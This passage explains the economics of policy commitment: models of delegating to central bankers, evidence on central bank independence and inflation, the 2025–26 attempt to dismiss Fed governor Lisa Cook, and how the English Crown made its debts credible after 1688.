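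Writing the rule into a constitution makes it even harder to revoke, but Rogoff thought that even a constitution might ultimately depend on reputation, because people keep it when they expect something worse to follow from revoking it. He suggested that a state could strengthen a monetary rule by tying it to many other commitments, so that breaking one would damage trust in all of them.

A court can also set aside a constitutional rule without an amendment. McCallum (2010), in *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy*, reads the monetary clauses of the United States Constitution as requiring money based on metal. The Supreme Court nevertheless put the country on paper money in the Legal Tender Cases of 1870 to 1884. McCallum thinks a return to metallic money would apparently require an amendment.

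### Delegation and reputation together

Jensen also found that an override cost can make it harder for a government to rely on its reputation. Without delegation, a government in the running example needs a discount factor of at least 1/2 to keep its promise. If it delegates with φ = 1, its gain from cheating falls from 2 to 2/3, because it must bear the cost of changing the banker's terms. But its loss from a year of distrust falls from 4 to 0.8, because even a distrusted government now has inflation of just 0.4. The discount factor must therefore be at least 5/6. This threshold approaches 1 as φ rises, because the override cost reduces the loss from distrust proportionally more than the gain from cheating.

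Driffill and Rotondi, in *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, reply that delegation does more than relocate the problem. In their scheme, the government announces a tougher charge than it intends to apply. With φ = 1, it announces 5.6 and applies 4. The public expects this, and inflation is zero. The government could still cut the charge below 4, but the penalty for departing from its announcement grows with the square of the distance. It is already 1.6 away, so any further cut would add heavily to the penalty. Cheating would gain it only about 0.03, while a year of distrust would lose it 0.16. The formula in Driffill and Rotondi's *Appendix to ‘Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation’* implies that a discount factor of 1/6 is enough to deter cheating.

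The scheme achieves zero inflation in economies where neither delegation nor reputation could do so alone, but the gap between announcement and practice adds to the government's loss every year. With a discount factor of 1/6, the gap adds 0.64 a year and brings the total loss to 4.64, barely below the 4.8 it would be without any reputation. A more patient government, with a discount factor of 0.4, needs a smaller gap. It can announce about 4.7, and its loss is about 4.1. In both cases, the public has to trust a government that departs from its announcement every year, and has to know the exact size of the departure.

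Rotondi had earlier proposed relying on the banker's reputation instead. Jensen's banker just responds to whatever terms she faces, while Rotondi's announces an inflation target and wants people to keep believing her. If this banker would keep inflation at zero even after the government cut her charge, the government would incur the override cost for nothing, so it leaves her terms alone. The cost must be high enough for this to work, but it need not be infinite. Rotondi cites a similar observation by McCallum, who thought in 1997 that the main effect of New Zealand's arrangements was to make it harder for the government to press the bank to inflate. Reputation is a weaker defence if the government can replace the banker with someone who has no reputation to protect.

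### The value of an agent who can respond

McCallum's objection also raises the question of why a government that can make delegation credible does not commit to its policy directly by the same means. Perino answers with a model in which delegation and direct commitment use the same means.

A government wants a firm to develop a new technology and promises to pay on completion. Once the work is done, it would prefer not to pay. It can write the promise into law, which takes time and political effort, and repealing the law takes the same amount. If the government values that time and effort at 5, the firm can believe any promise of up to 5, because repealing the law would save the government no more than that. A constitutional amendment takes more effort to pass and repeal, so it can secure a larger payment.

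If everyone knows in advance what the project will be worth, the government gains nothing by having an official set the payment. The official, like a law, can promise no more than 5, because the government would override him, so McCallum is right in this case. An official helps when the project's value becomes clear only later and no law can list all the possibilities. A law that promises 5 makes the government pay 5 even for a project worth almost nothing, while an official can offer 2. The firm learns the project's value before it starts work and knows how the official will respond, so it puts less effort into a poor project. Because the government then wastes less on poor projects, a higher ceiling on payments becomes more attractive. The government therefore chooses a law that is harder to repeal and can promise more for good projects.

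Central banks fit this argument. In the running example, the expected loss is 6 with a bank that can respond to shocks and 8 with a fixed rule, so the government has more reason to make the bank hard to override. But Perino simply assumes that the official is free of the government's temptation. The official considers how payments affect the firm's effort even when setting them after the firm has done the work.

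### Deals the public cannot see

The government and the banker may both want to change the contract. Suppose people expect zero inflation and the banker, who shares society's aims, pays Walsh's charge of 4 per point of inflation. If she keeps inflation at zero, her loss is 4. If she raises it to 1, her loss from inflation and output falls to 2, but the charge brings her total to 6, so she refuses. If the government waives the charge, inflation of 1 cuts her loss from 4 to 2 and the government's by the same amount. Al-Nowaihi, Levine and Mandilaras (2006), in *Central Bank Independence and the ‘Free Lunch Puzzle’*, conclude that the contract is not credible unless something else enforces it, such as an institution or concern for reputation.

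The two sides can also keep their deal secret. Rotondi cites a warning by the economists Obstfeld and Rogoff that a government can always compensate a central banker, openly or in secret, for what she loses by inflating. A secret deal would not change the official contract. People who suspect such a deal have no reason to lower their expectations of inflation, even if the government has not made one.

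Delegation can help even if it only moves the government's temptation from setting policy to changing the terms of delegation, because the public can see those changes more easily. People often cannot tell whether a government raised inflation deliberately or was unlucky, but they can see a new law or appointment. Rotondi describes two models, one by al-Nowaihi and Levine and the other by Herrendorf, in which the government can commit itself because the public sees the terms of delegation, even though it cannot fully monitor policy. Jensen replied that these models assume away secrecy, so the improvement comes from transparency and not from delegation itself. Even on his view, a government may gain from moving the temptation, as long as it has no private way to influence the bank.

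### Lent authority

Companies face the same problem when a boss lets a subordinate decide. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) argues that no contract inside an organisation can hand over the right to decide, because the boss can always overturn the subordinate's decision. Formal authority stays at the top, and the boss can only lend the right to decide through an informal promise, which both sides keep because they value the relationship.

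In one model, a subordinate looks for projects and proposes them to the boss. She promises to approve them, even if some are bad for her, because people work harder to find projects when they expect approval. Suppose this extra effort will be worth 40 to her over the years. She will approve a project that leaves her 30 worse off, but she will veto one that leaves her 50 worse off and accept the loss of trust. The subordinate's authority, much like the bank's, therefore holds only up to a threshold.

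The threshold also depends on how well the boss would do without the subordinate's trust. If she finds another way to motivate people and trust is now worth only 20 to her, she will veto the project that lowers her payoff by 30. *From Incentives to Control to Adaptation* (Gibbons, Baker and Murphy, 2022) found the same effect for bonuses. A formal pay scheme can be such a good fallback that the parties can't sustain an informal promise, even though it would have been better. They might then gain by making the formal scheme impossible. Jensen's override cost also weakens reputation by improving the fallback.

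A boss can go further and turn the subordinate's unit into a separate firm that the subordinate owns. Courts protect the new owner against her, so she can no longer veto the firm's projects, though the owner may be tempted to pursue ones that harm her. A government that wants to give up a power in the same way needs a court it cannot overrule.

### Waiting before committing

A government that could commit irreversibly might still prefer to wait. Haubrich and Ritter (1995), in *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*, treat commitment like an investment that a firm cannot undo, such as building a factory. A government that keeps its discretion can still commit later, and earlier comparisons of rules and discretion left out the value of this option.

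In the first example, the government sees this year's shock before deciding whether to adopt a permanent rule of zero inflation. If it had to choose once and for all between the rule and discretion, it would choose the rule whatever the shock. When it can wait, it puts off the decision about 30 per cent of the time, when shocks are large and discretion is most useful. If the variance of the shocks is a tenth higher, it waits about 35 per cent of the time. This agrees with Strotz's explanation of why people so rarely bind themselves, but the delay is short. The chance that the government goes five years without committing is about 1 in 400 with the original variance and 1 in 180 with the higher variance.

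Haubrich and Ritter accept that sovereign governments can hardly ever bind themselves irrevocably, so their second model includes one cost for making a commitment and another for breaking it. An ordinary law is fairly easy to pass and repeal, while a constitutional amendment is hard to adopt and hard to undo. The government commits when shocks are small and breaks the commitment when they are very large. In between, it keeps whatever arrangement it already has, so two governments in identical economies can have different policies because of their histories. If the cost of committing is high enough, the government never commits. Raising the cost of breaking a commitment makes it last through larger shocks. In their numerical example, this hardly discourages the government from committing, because it expects that it will rarely want to break the commitment.

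New Zealand's central bank law has a section that lets the Treasury override the bank. The United States left the gold standard during the Civil War and did not commit to returning until 1875, when Congress passed an act to restore gold payments by 1879. Haubrich and Ritter see this as a government abandoning a rule in an emergency and later taking on the burden of adopting it again. Others see it as a single rule with an exception for wars, which people could accept because they can easily tell when there is a war.

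## Do independent central banks hold inflation down, and do governments leave them alone?

If delegation works as Rogoff and Walsh describe, inflation should be lower where central banks are more independent. Alesina and Summers (1993) tested this in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, using 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. They gave each central bank a score from 1 to 4 by averaging two earlier indices, which drew mainly on statutes. The indices covered such things as who appoints the governor and whether the bank has to lend to the government. Half of the countries are enough to show the pattern:

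| Country | Independence score | Average inflation, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4 | 3.0 |
| Switzerland | 4 | 3.2 |
| United States | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Japan | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 6.7 |
| Italy | 1.75 | 7.3 |
| Spain | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| New Zealand | 1 | 7.6 |

Across all 16 countries, the correlation between the score and average inflation is about −0.84, and inflation is about 1.6 percentage points lower for each extra point on the scale. Leaving out Germany and Switzerland weakens the correlation only to about −0.75. Growth was neither lower nor more variable in the countries with independent banks. The finding on variability fits poorly with Rogoff's model, which implies that output should vary more under a conservative banker. Lower inflation with no apparent downside is the "free lunch" in the title of al-Nowaihi, Levine and Mandilaras's paper.

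We can't infer from sixteen averages what would have happened if Spain had adopted Germany's statute in 1955. Spain was a dictatorship for most of the period, and many Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923. The two countries differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of a law.

In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) scored the legal independence of central banks in up to 72 countries over four decades. They based the scores on 16 features of each bank's statute, including the governor's term of office, the bank's objectives and the limits on its lending to the government. Higher scores went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones.

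For developing countries, they found it more informative to count how often the central bank governor changed. Argentina's law gave the governor a four-year term, but by custom governors offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and the country averaged nearly one new governor a year. Frequent turnover in developing countries was associated with high inflation.

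The turnover of central bank governors is a closer measure of independence in practice than a statute is. But a governor who does whatever the government wants may keep the job for decades, so low turnover can be a sign of obedience. Governments also sack governors because inflation is already high, and Cukierman and colleagues found signs that turnover and inflation each affected the other.

### Before and after a reform

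Newer datasets follow each country's law over time, so researchers can compare the same country at different times. *Trends in Central Bank Independence* (Romelli, 2024) covers 155 countries from 1923 to 2023 and counts 370 reforms. Reform slowed after the 2008 financial crisis, but the trend towards greater legal independence resumed from about 2016. *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga, 2025) extends another index to 192 countries.

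Comparing a country before and after a change in its central bank law controls for anything that stays the same, such as a long-standing dislike of inflation, but not for things that change along with the law. Many countries reformed their central banks in the 1990s, when inflation was falling almost everywhere, often as part of a larger package that also cut budget deficits.

Estimates differ on whether central bank independence lowers inflation. In *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Revisited* (2010), Klomp and de Haan studied more than 100 countries from 1980 to 2005, let the effect of independence vary by country, and found it significant in only a minority of them. In *More Effective than We Thought* (2020), Garriga and Rodriguez found that legal independence lowered inflation in a sample of 118 developing countries, with a larger effect in democracies. These results are compatible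 if the same statute lowers inflation a lot in some countries and not at all in others.

Britain provides a cleaner test of whether people believe such a reform will hold inflation down. On 6 May 1997, five days after a general election, the new Labour government unexpectedly let the Bank of England set interest rates. Britain issues both ordinary bonds and bonds whose payments rise with prices, and the gap between their yields shows roughly how much inflation investors expect. Spiegel (1998), in *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Expectations*, found that expected long-run inflation fell by about half a percentage point after the announcement. Nothing else about Britain changed that quickly, but investors also learned something from the announcement about a party that had been out of office for 18 years, so part of the fall may reflect a better opinion of the government.

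### What the law may be standing in for

Adam Posen argued that central banks' legal independence and low inflation go together because a politically strong financial sector produces both. Banks and other lenders lose when inflation erodes what borrowers owe them, so they lobby for an independent central bank and defend it when it raises interest rates. In *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995), he built an index of the financial sector's opposition to inflation and its power to act on that opposition, using indirect signs such as whether banks may engage in every kind of financial business and whether the country is a federation. The index predicted both independence and inflation, and once he allowed for it, independence explained nothing more about inflation.

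The general public may play a similar role. *Inflation Culture, Central Bank Independence and Price Stability* (Hayo, 1998) found in European opinion surveys that people in low-inflation countries reacted more strongly when prices rose.

Posen's index only loosely measures what he wanted to capture, because federations differ from other states in many ways. His separate test in *Central Bank Independence and Disinflationary Credibility* (1998) is harder to dismiss. If people believe an independent bank's promises, it should be able to bring inflation down with a milder recession, since wages adjust as soon as it announces its plan. He found no such advantage in rich countries, where those with independent banks lost at least as much output during disinflation as the others did. Independent banks may therefore have kept inflation low by being willing to cause recessions, with little help from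 expectations.

James Forder argued in *Central Bank Independence: Reassessing the Measurements* (1999) that economists had used data on the content of statutes to test a theory about how central banks behave. A central bank can be more or less independent in practice than in law, so a correlation between statutes and inflation neither confirms nor refutes the theory. For example, the United States' independence score of 3.5 covers the early 1970s, when President Nixon pressed Federal Reserve chairman Arthur Burns to ease policy before an election.

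*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) predicts that central bank reform should help most in countries where the government is moderately constrained. Where nothing restrains the ruler, a new central bank law should have no effect because the ruler will ignore it. Where strong courts and legislatures already restrain the government, the law should have little effect because policy was not very bad to begin with. The paper sorts countries by how constrained the executive had been in the past and finds this pattern in how inflation changed after reforms. It also finds that government spending tended to rise where reform worked, perhaps because politicians who could no longer print money looked for another way to reward supporters.

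Acemoglu and Robinson recount in *Why Nations Fail* (2012) that Zimbabwe made its central bank independent in 1995, when inflation was around 20 per cent, and that inflation reached 66,000 per cent in 2007.

The study's middle group, countries with moderate constraints, is fairly small, and these countries may have had other reasons to improve when they did. But the result is consistent with the conflicting estimates from larger samples and with Rogoff's remark that a legal obstacle holds only if someone with influence wants to use it.

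### How often governments interfere

In *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, Carola Binder (2021) measured interference by searching the country reports of two investor advisory firms for signs that governments were pressuring 118 central banks from 2010 onwards. In a typical year about one bank in ten was under pressure, nearly always to loosen policy. Legal independence gave little protection. Pressure was associated with higher and more persistent inflation, although governments may also complain most when inflation has already forced the bank to raise rates. Her data exclude any pressure that analysts did not hear about, so one in ten is probably too low.

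Thomas Drechsel's *Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024) comes closer to establishing cause and effect by using presidents' diaries and other archives. He counted personal contacts between American presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016, including 160 under Nixon and six under Clinton. Because contact doesn't always involve pressure, he used Nixon's well-documented campaign against Fed chairman Arthur Burns to identify pressure in the data. He estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, eventually raises the price level by 7 or 8 per cent, with no lasting gain in output.

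The theory predicts this for a government that cannot commit, but the number depends heavily on one episode. Nixon also froze wages and prices and ended the dollar's link to gold in 1971, and a statistical model can only partly separate the effects of these events from those of his pressure on Burns.

Public criticism can affect expectations even if the bank never gives in. *Threats to Central Bank Independence* (Bianchi, Gómez-Cram and colleagues, 2023) studies how investors' interest rate forecasts changed in the minutes around tweets in which Donald Trump attacked the Federal Reserve during his first term. Investors lowered their forecasts after these tweets, so they expected at least some of the pressure to work.

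### Turkey

Turkey made its central bank independent by law in 2001, and inflation fell from over 50 per cent to single digits within three years. In July 2018, decrees that accompanied Turkey's move to a presidential system gave the president sole power to appoint the governor. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who maintains that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed governors in July 2019, November 2020 and March 2021.

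The third, Naci Ağbal, had been in the job for four months when he was dismissed, two days after raising the main interest rate from 17 to 19 per cent. The lira fell by as much as 15 per cent when markets reopened. His successor began cutting the rate in September and brought it down to 14 per cent by the end of the year, while inflation rose. In October 2022, the rate was 10.5 per cent and official inflation was 85.5 per cent. Energy prices were pushing up inflation elsewhere too, but in the euro area it peaked that month at 10.6 per cent.

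Erdoğan won re-election in May 2023 and then changed course. A new team at the central bank raised the interest rate from 8.5 to 50 per cent in nine months, yet inflation was still above 30 per cent in late 2025. Markets had reacted sharply and almost at once to the dismissals, but the losses fell mainly on people who held lira or earned wages in it, and they were not large enough to make the president stop. The law did not prevent the dismissals, because he had already rewritten it by decree.

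### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

The law did much more in the United States. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve serve 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". No president had tried to remove one until August 2025. On 20 August, William Pulte, who heads the federal housing finance regulator, published a letter accusing governor Lisa Cook of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the board, she had claimed two homes at once as her main residence to get better loan terms. Less than half an hour later, Trump, who had repeatedly demanded lower interest rates, called on her to resign. On 25 August, he announced that he had fired her.

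Cook denies the accusation, and prosecutors have not charged her. Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* cites a Reuters report that other documents for one of the loans described the property as a vacation home. Cook sued, and a district court ordered that she stay in office while the case continued.

The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order. The Court refused by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook*, decided on 29 June 2026. The government had argued that courts cannot review a president's finding of cause, that any concern about a governor's integrity is cause enough, and that a court cannot keep a dismissed governor in her seat during the case. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that accepting any one of these arguments would in effect let presidents fire governors at will.

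The third argument matters a great deal because, if a wrongly dismissed governor could only collect back pay years later, the president would have controlled her vote on interest rates in the meantime, which is all he needs from an override.

The majority did not fully define "cause", but it set a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Courts may also ask whether the president just wants a "more congenial" replacement. Without such limits, Roberts wrote, any past misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, and governors would keep this in mind when they voted. The central banker in Lohmann's model behaves this way, giving in just enough to keep her job.

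Cook won on a narrower point. Under a rule the Court stated in 1901, an officer with a fixed term must receive notice and a hearing before removal. Trump had given her no account of the evidence, no way to respond and no deadline. The required hearing can take place entirely on paper, and it does not have to persuade the president.

### Why the trade commission lost the same protection

On the same day, the Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Congress created the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, in 1914, a year after the Federal Reserve. Its commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms and could previously be dismissed only for cause, a protection the Court upheld in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. Trump fired one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, in March 2025. Unlike Cook, she was out of office for much of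 her case, because the justices suspended the order reinstating her.

Six justices then ruled that the protection itself was unconstitutional and overruled what remained of the 1935 precedent. Roberts's main reason was that the commission "unquestionably exercises executive power", so the president must control it, as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). Dozens of other agencies have similar protections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, though the ruling dealt only with the commission.

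The Federal Reserve supervises banks and enforces rules against them, which also looks like executive power. Roberts exempted it on historical grounds. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. Congress realised, in his words, that it would have to "tie its own hands", and chartered a bank whose directors answered only to private stockholders. The First Bank of the United States followed in 1791, and the Second, for which the president appointed only five of the 25 directors, in 1816. Alexander Hamilton wanted private directors because they could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies", and he warned that even a suspicion of political control would damage the bank's credit. Roberts concluded that the founding generation had accepted a central bank outside the president's control and that the Federal Reserve continues that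 tradition.

Hamilton reasoned much as the economists did two centuries later, but his argument is open to attack as a way to separate the two agencies, because the early banks were mostly private companies with far less power over other banks. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings and objected that the Court had settled a constitutional question the government had not raised. Brookings concludes that a majority of the justices made a policy judgement that presidential control of interest rates would do unacceptable harm. Roberts more or less acknowledged this motive when he declined to "sow doubt" about the status of one of the world's most important financial institutions.

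The voting supports that reading. The three justices who dissented in *Slaughter* (Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson) would have protected both agencies, and they supplied three of the five votes for Cook. Only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases, so just two of the nine justices treated the Federal Reserve differently from the trade commission. Brookings nevertheless expects the five votes to hold for the foreseeable future.

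According to a footnote in *Cook*, the exemption allows for the Federal Reserve's existing enforcement powers, but the Court might not extend it to new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy. If the Court did not extend it, a president could cite a disagreement about regulation to remove a governor whose votes on interest rates he disliked.

### The second attempt

Another footnote allowed Trump to try again if he gave Cook proper notice and a chance to respond. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* reports that he promised "appropriate action immediately" on the day of the ruling. By early August, the White House had restarted the process, according to ABC News' *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook* (2026).

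On 9 October, it set up a three-member "committee of inquiry" to recommend whether there is cause to fire her. President Taft convened a committee of the same name before dismissing two customs officials, and the majority opinion had mentioned it as an example of more process than the law demands. The new committee's members are Trump's chief economic adviser, his labor secretary and the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, all of whom he appointed. Rugaber (2026), in *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*, reports her lawyers' complaint that the adviser, Kevin Hassett, had already said publicly that the president had cause.

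The White House first wanted the hearing in early November. Cook's lawyers replied that she would be in Europe on official business and could not attend until after the Federal Reserve's meeting on 8 and 9 December. The committee then warned that it might draw "adverse inferences" if she stayed away. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that her lawyers refused outright on 17 November and called the committee a façade for a decision already made. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fed Governor Lisa Cook refuses White House hearing on Dec. 14* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, gives the hearing date as 14 December.

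In early December 2026, more than 15 months after Trump announced her dismissal, Cook still has her vote. If he dismisses her again after the hearing, the courts will have to decide for the first time whether the allegations amount to cause. They will also have to decide whether she stays in office in the meantime. She won that point in June because there had been no hearing, but next time a judge may have to look at the evidence before deciding it.

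### Law, markets and political opposition

So far, the law has hindered Trump mainly by delaying him. As Rogoff's argument about slow legislatures implies, a dismissal that takes well over a year is of little use for a quick boost to output. It is more useful to a president who wants a different board for the rest of his term, and how well the law protects the board from such a president depends on what the courts finally accept as cause for dismissal.

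Markets seem to have exerted some of their influence through the judges. The bond market reacted only mildly when Trump announced Cook's dismissal in August 2025, perhaps because investors did not care, or because they expected the courts to stop him. The justices had investors in mind. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* notes that the Court released the two rulings together, about half an hour before Roberts announced *Cook* from the bench, so traders had no time to wonder whether *Slaughter* applied to the Federal Reserve too.

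In a separate dispute, the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, then the Fed chair, over his testimony to Congress about a building renovation. A judge threw out the subpoenas. The department closed the case in April 2026, reportedly because at least one Republican on the Senate Banking Committee would not advance the nomination of Powell's successor, Kevin Warsh, until it did. A single senator had this much leverage because Trump needed the Senate to confirm his own candidate.

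Andrew Jackson suffered no such penalty when he vetoed the bill to extend the charter of the Second Bank in 1832, and voters re-elected him easily. He did not have to dismiss any directors, because the charter was due to expire and he only had to prevent its renewal. Roberts blames the resulting lack of a central bank for much of the damage done by the financial panics of the following decades, but that harm came too late, and fell on too many other people, to influence Jackson.

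Congress removed this weakness in 1927, when it gave the Federal Reserve a charter with no expiry date. The ruling in *Cook* protects governors from the president, but Congress can still change the law. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) points out that Congress would need only an ordinary law to delete the words "for cause" from the Federal Reserve Act.

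## How did the English Crown bind itself after 1688?

In the early seventeenth century, an English king could often change the terms of a bargain on his own, at his lenders' expense, whereas an American president cannot rewrite the Federal Reserve Act without Congress. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) argues that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 made the Crown's promises believable. That year, the Dutch leader William of Orange landed with an army at the invitation of King James II's English opponents. James fled, and Parliament gave the throne to William and his wife Mary. By 1697, the government owed more than fifteen times as much as it had under James.

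### Lending to a Stuart king

The Stuarts came to the English throne in 1603. By tradition, a king paid for ordinary government from his own lands, import duties and feudal rights, and asked Parliament for taxes mainly in wartime. This income was too small. In 1617, James I spent £486,000 and took in £450,000. He and his son Charles I covered the gaps partly by selling Crown lands, which reduced their later income.

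The Stuart kings also borrowed, and once they had the money they were tempted to break their promise to repay it. In 1617, James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. When the year was up, he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. He then paid no interest for several years. In 1624, the Crown cut the rate to 8 per cent without the lenders' agreement, and it did not repay them until 1628.

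Few people would volunteer for such a loan, so the Stuarts obtained most of their loans by threats. When Charles I raised a forced loan in 1626, his officials jailed some of the leading refusers and conscripted others for service abroad. Buyers of titles fared little better. James I offered the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number. Once the first buyers had paid, he had an incentive to sell more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220.

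Lenders who had a choice charged the Crown for the risk that it would not repay. Shortly before 1688, the Dutch could borrow for long periods at 4 per cent, while the English Crown paid between 6 and 30 per cent on small, short loans. A lender who could safely earn 4 per cent in Holland, and who cared only about his average return, would need about 6 per cent on a one-year loan if he saw a one in fifty chance that the king would repay nothing. If the chance were one in five, he would need 30 per cent, because 1.30 × 4/5 = 1.04.

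A higher interest rate also makes default more tempting, because the king has more to gain by not paying. Beyond some point, lenders do better to refuse a loan than to charge more. Pincus and Robinson, in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, think the later Stuarts had reached that point and could not have borrowed large sums at any rate.

### The Stop of the Exchequer

Charles II, who reigned from 1660, borrowed heavily from London goldsmiths. They worked as bankers and lent him money they had borrowed from customers. The *Introduction* to the *Calendar of Treasury Books* finds that Charles repaid his loans faithfully until the end of 1671.

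On 2 January 1672, the Privy Council announced that the Exchequer, the royal treasury, would stop repaying most of its debts until 31 December. Charles II's neighbours were preparing for war, and he wanted the money for his fleet. The Council offered creditors 6 per cent interest in the meantime and promised that nobody would be "defrauded of any thing that is justly due to him". On 11 December, it extended the stop to the following May, saying that the same necessities continued.

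The default covered only about £1 million that Charles owed to the bankers, out of a total debt of roughly £2.25 million, according to the second part of the Calendar of Treasury Books' *Introduction* (1908). The Exchequer went on repaying many private individuals. The January declaration also exempted loans secured on a tax that Parliament had recently voted, so a lender with that security was already safer than one who had only the king's promise.

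Parliament had promised Charles £1.2 million a year, but the taxes it assigned to him brought in only £800,000 to £900,000. The editor concludes that no government could have avoided default on that income. If so, stricter rules alone would not have protected the bankers, because the king lacked the money to pay them.

One of the victims was Robert Williamson, who had lent £1,000 to the goldsmith Sir Robert Vyner. In 1677, Charles granted the goldsmiths perpetual annuities in place of the debts, and Williamson accepted £60 a year from Vyner's share. The payments stopped in 1683. After the Revolution, Williamson sued the Crown.

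### Taxes and courts

The Bill of Rights of 1689 restored Parliament's exclusive right to raise taxes by declaring it illegal for the Crown to raise money without Parliament's consent. This ruled out forced loans and the import duties that Charles I had collected on his own authority. Parliament also began to check how the king spent the money it gave him, and it could refuse him money the next year if he broke these rules.

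Little of this was new as law. Pincus and Robinson point out that Parliament had already set up checks on royal spending in 1624, 1644 and 1667. The Bill of Rights said only that parliaments should meet frequently, and a fourteenth-century statute had already called for annual meetings. In practice, though, a great deal changed. Kings since Henry IV had received the customs duties for life. William wanted the same, but Parliament granted them to him for only four years. Parliament also met every year from 1689.

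The king also lost control over where people could bring a case. The early Stuarts had issued rules by proclamation and enforced them through prerogative courts, which answered to the Crown. The best known, the Star Chamber, could reverse ordinary courts' judgments against the king. Parliament had abolished it in 1641. North and Weingast count the end of the prerogative courts among the gains of the Revolution, but the Bill of Rights mainly confirmed the earlier ban, after James II had set up a similar body for church affairs. Property disputes now went to the common-law courts, whose judges could refuse to enforce illegal royal orders.

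Judges needed protection too, because James I had dismissed Chief Justice Coke and Charles I had dismissed Chief Justice Crew for ruling against the Crown. Protection came late. Klerman and Mahoney (2003), in *The Value of Judicial Independence*, report that a committee struck a clause on judges' tenure out of the Bill of Rights, and that William and his allies defeated two similar bills in 1692. William appointed judges to serve during good behaviour, but he could still return to the old terms, which let the king dismiss them at will.

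In the Act of Settlement of 1701, which secured a Protestant succession, the Commons finally included a clause that let a king remove a judge only if both Houses of Parliament asked him to. Klerman and Mahoney think the Commons chose that bill because William wanted the rest of it too much to refuse his assent. The clause took effect only after the deaths of William and his successor, Anne. Even then, a judge's appointment ended when the monarch died, and George I declined to reappoint several judges in 1714. In 1761, Parliament allowed judges to stay in office after the monarch's death.

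Williamson's lawsuit, part of the Bankers' Case, tested whether a court could make the Crown pay. He won in the Court of Exchequer in 1692. The government appealed, and in 1696 Lord Somers, who presided over the appeal, overturned the judgment, although most of the judges who advised him supported the creditors. Somers thought the creditors should rely on "the honour and justice of the crown".

Williamson then appealed to the House of Lords. His printed argument, *The Case of the Plaintiff*, signed by Samuel Dodd, takes up the objection that a court that could order payments might tie up money the state needed in an emergency. Dodd replied that the judges were enforcing the king's own command, because Charles had ordered his officials in 1677 to pay the annuities without waiting for further warrant. On this view, the judges were like Ulysses's crew, holding the Crown to its earlier instruction.

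The Lords ruled for the creditors in January 1700, but payment resumed only when Parliament authorised it (Li 2019, *The Stop of the Exchequer and the Secondary Market*). By then the government had borrowed enormous sums, even though judges had no statutory tenure and it was unclear whether a creditor could sue the Crown. Independent courts can therefore explain little of the first surge in lending.

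### The Bank of England

Changes in how the government borrowed are a better explanation. During the war with France from 1689 to 1697, Parliament began to set aside a new tax for the interest on each long-term loan. The king could no longer decide each year whether to pay, as Charles II had done in 1672, and officials who diverted the money would be breaking a statute. At first, a lender still lost money if the tax assigned to his loan raised too little. In 1698 the government created a separate fund to cover such shortfalls.

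In 1694, the government needed another large loan, £1.2 million at 8 per cent, and allowed the subscribers to form a company, the Bank of England. Investors took two-thirds of the loan in three days and the rest within another ten, though its promoters had feared that it would sell slowly. The Bank managed the government's loan accounts and could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent.

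The Bank of England made it harder for the Crown to default on one group of lenders and turn to another, as medieval kings had done. Edward I confiscated the wealth of the Jews, who had been lending to him, once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. After 1694, the government relied for much of its new credit on the Bank, to which it already owed money. The historian Macaulay observed that the Bank would have had to stop its own payments at once if the government had stopped paying interest. A default would therefore have ruined a lender the government still needed.

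Borrowing from the Bank of England avoided a weakness in Barro and Gordon's account of reputation, in which a scattered public must agree on how long to distrust a government after it breaks a promise. The Bank's shareholders did not need such an agreement, because the Bank could not keep lending if the government did not pay it.

### Debt and interest

North and Weingast's figures show how quickly borrowing grew. The table's interest rates are for long-term loans made in or near the year shown.

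| Year | Government spending, £ million | Government debt, £ million | Interest rate, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 1.8 | 1.1 | No long-term loans; 6 to 30 on short ones |
| 1695 | 6.2 | 8.4 | 8 |
| 1697 | 7.9 | 16.7 | 6.3 |
| 1710 | 9.8 | 21.4 | 6.25 |
| 1720 | 6.0 | 54.0 | 5 |
| 1730 | 5.6 | 51.4 | 3 |

Government debt rose from 2 or 3 per cent of national income in 1688 to about 40 per cent in 1697, and by 1720 it was about as large as national income. The government did not reduce the debt through inflation, since prices in 1720 were close to their level in 1688.

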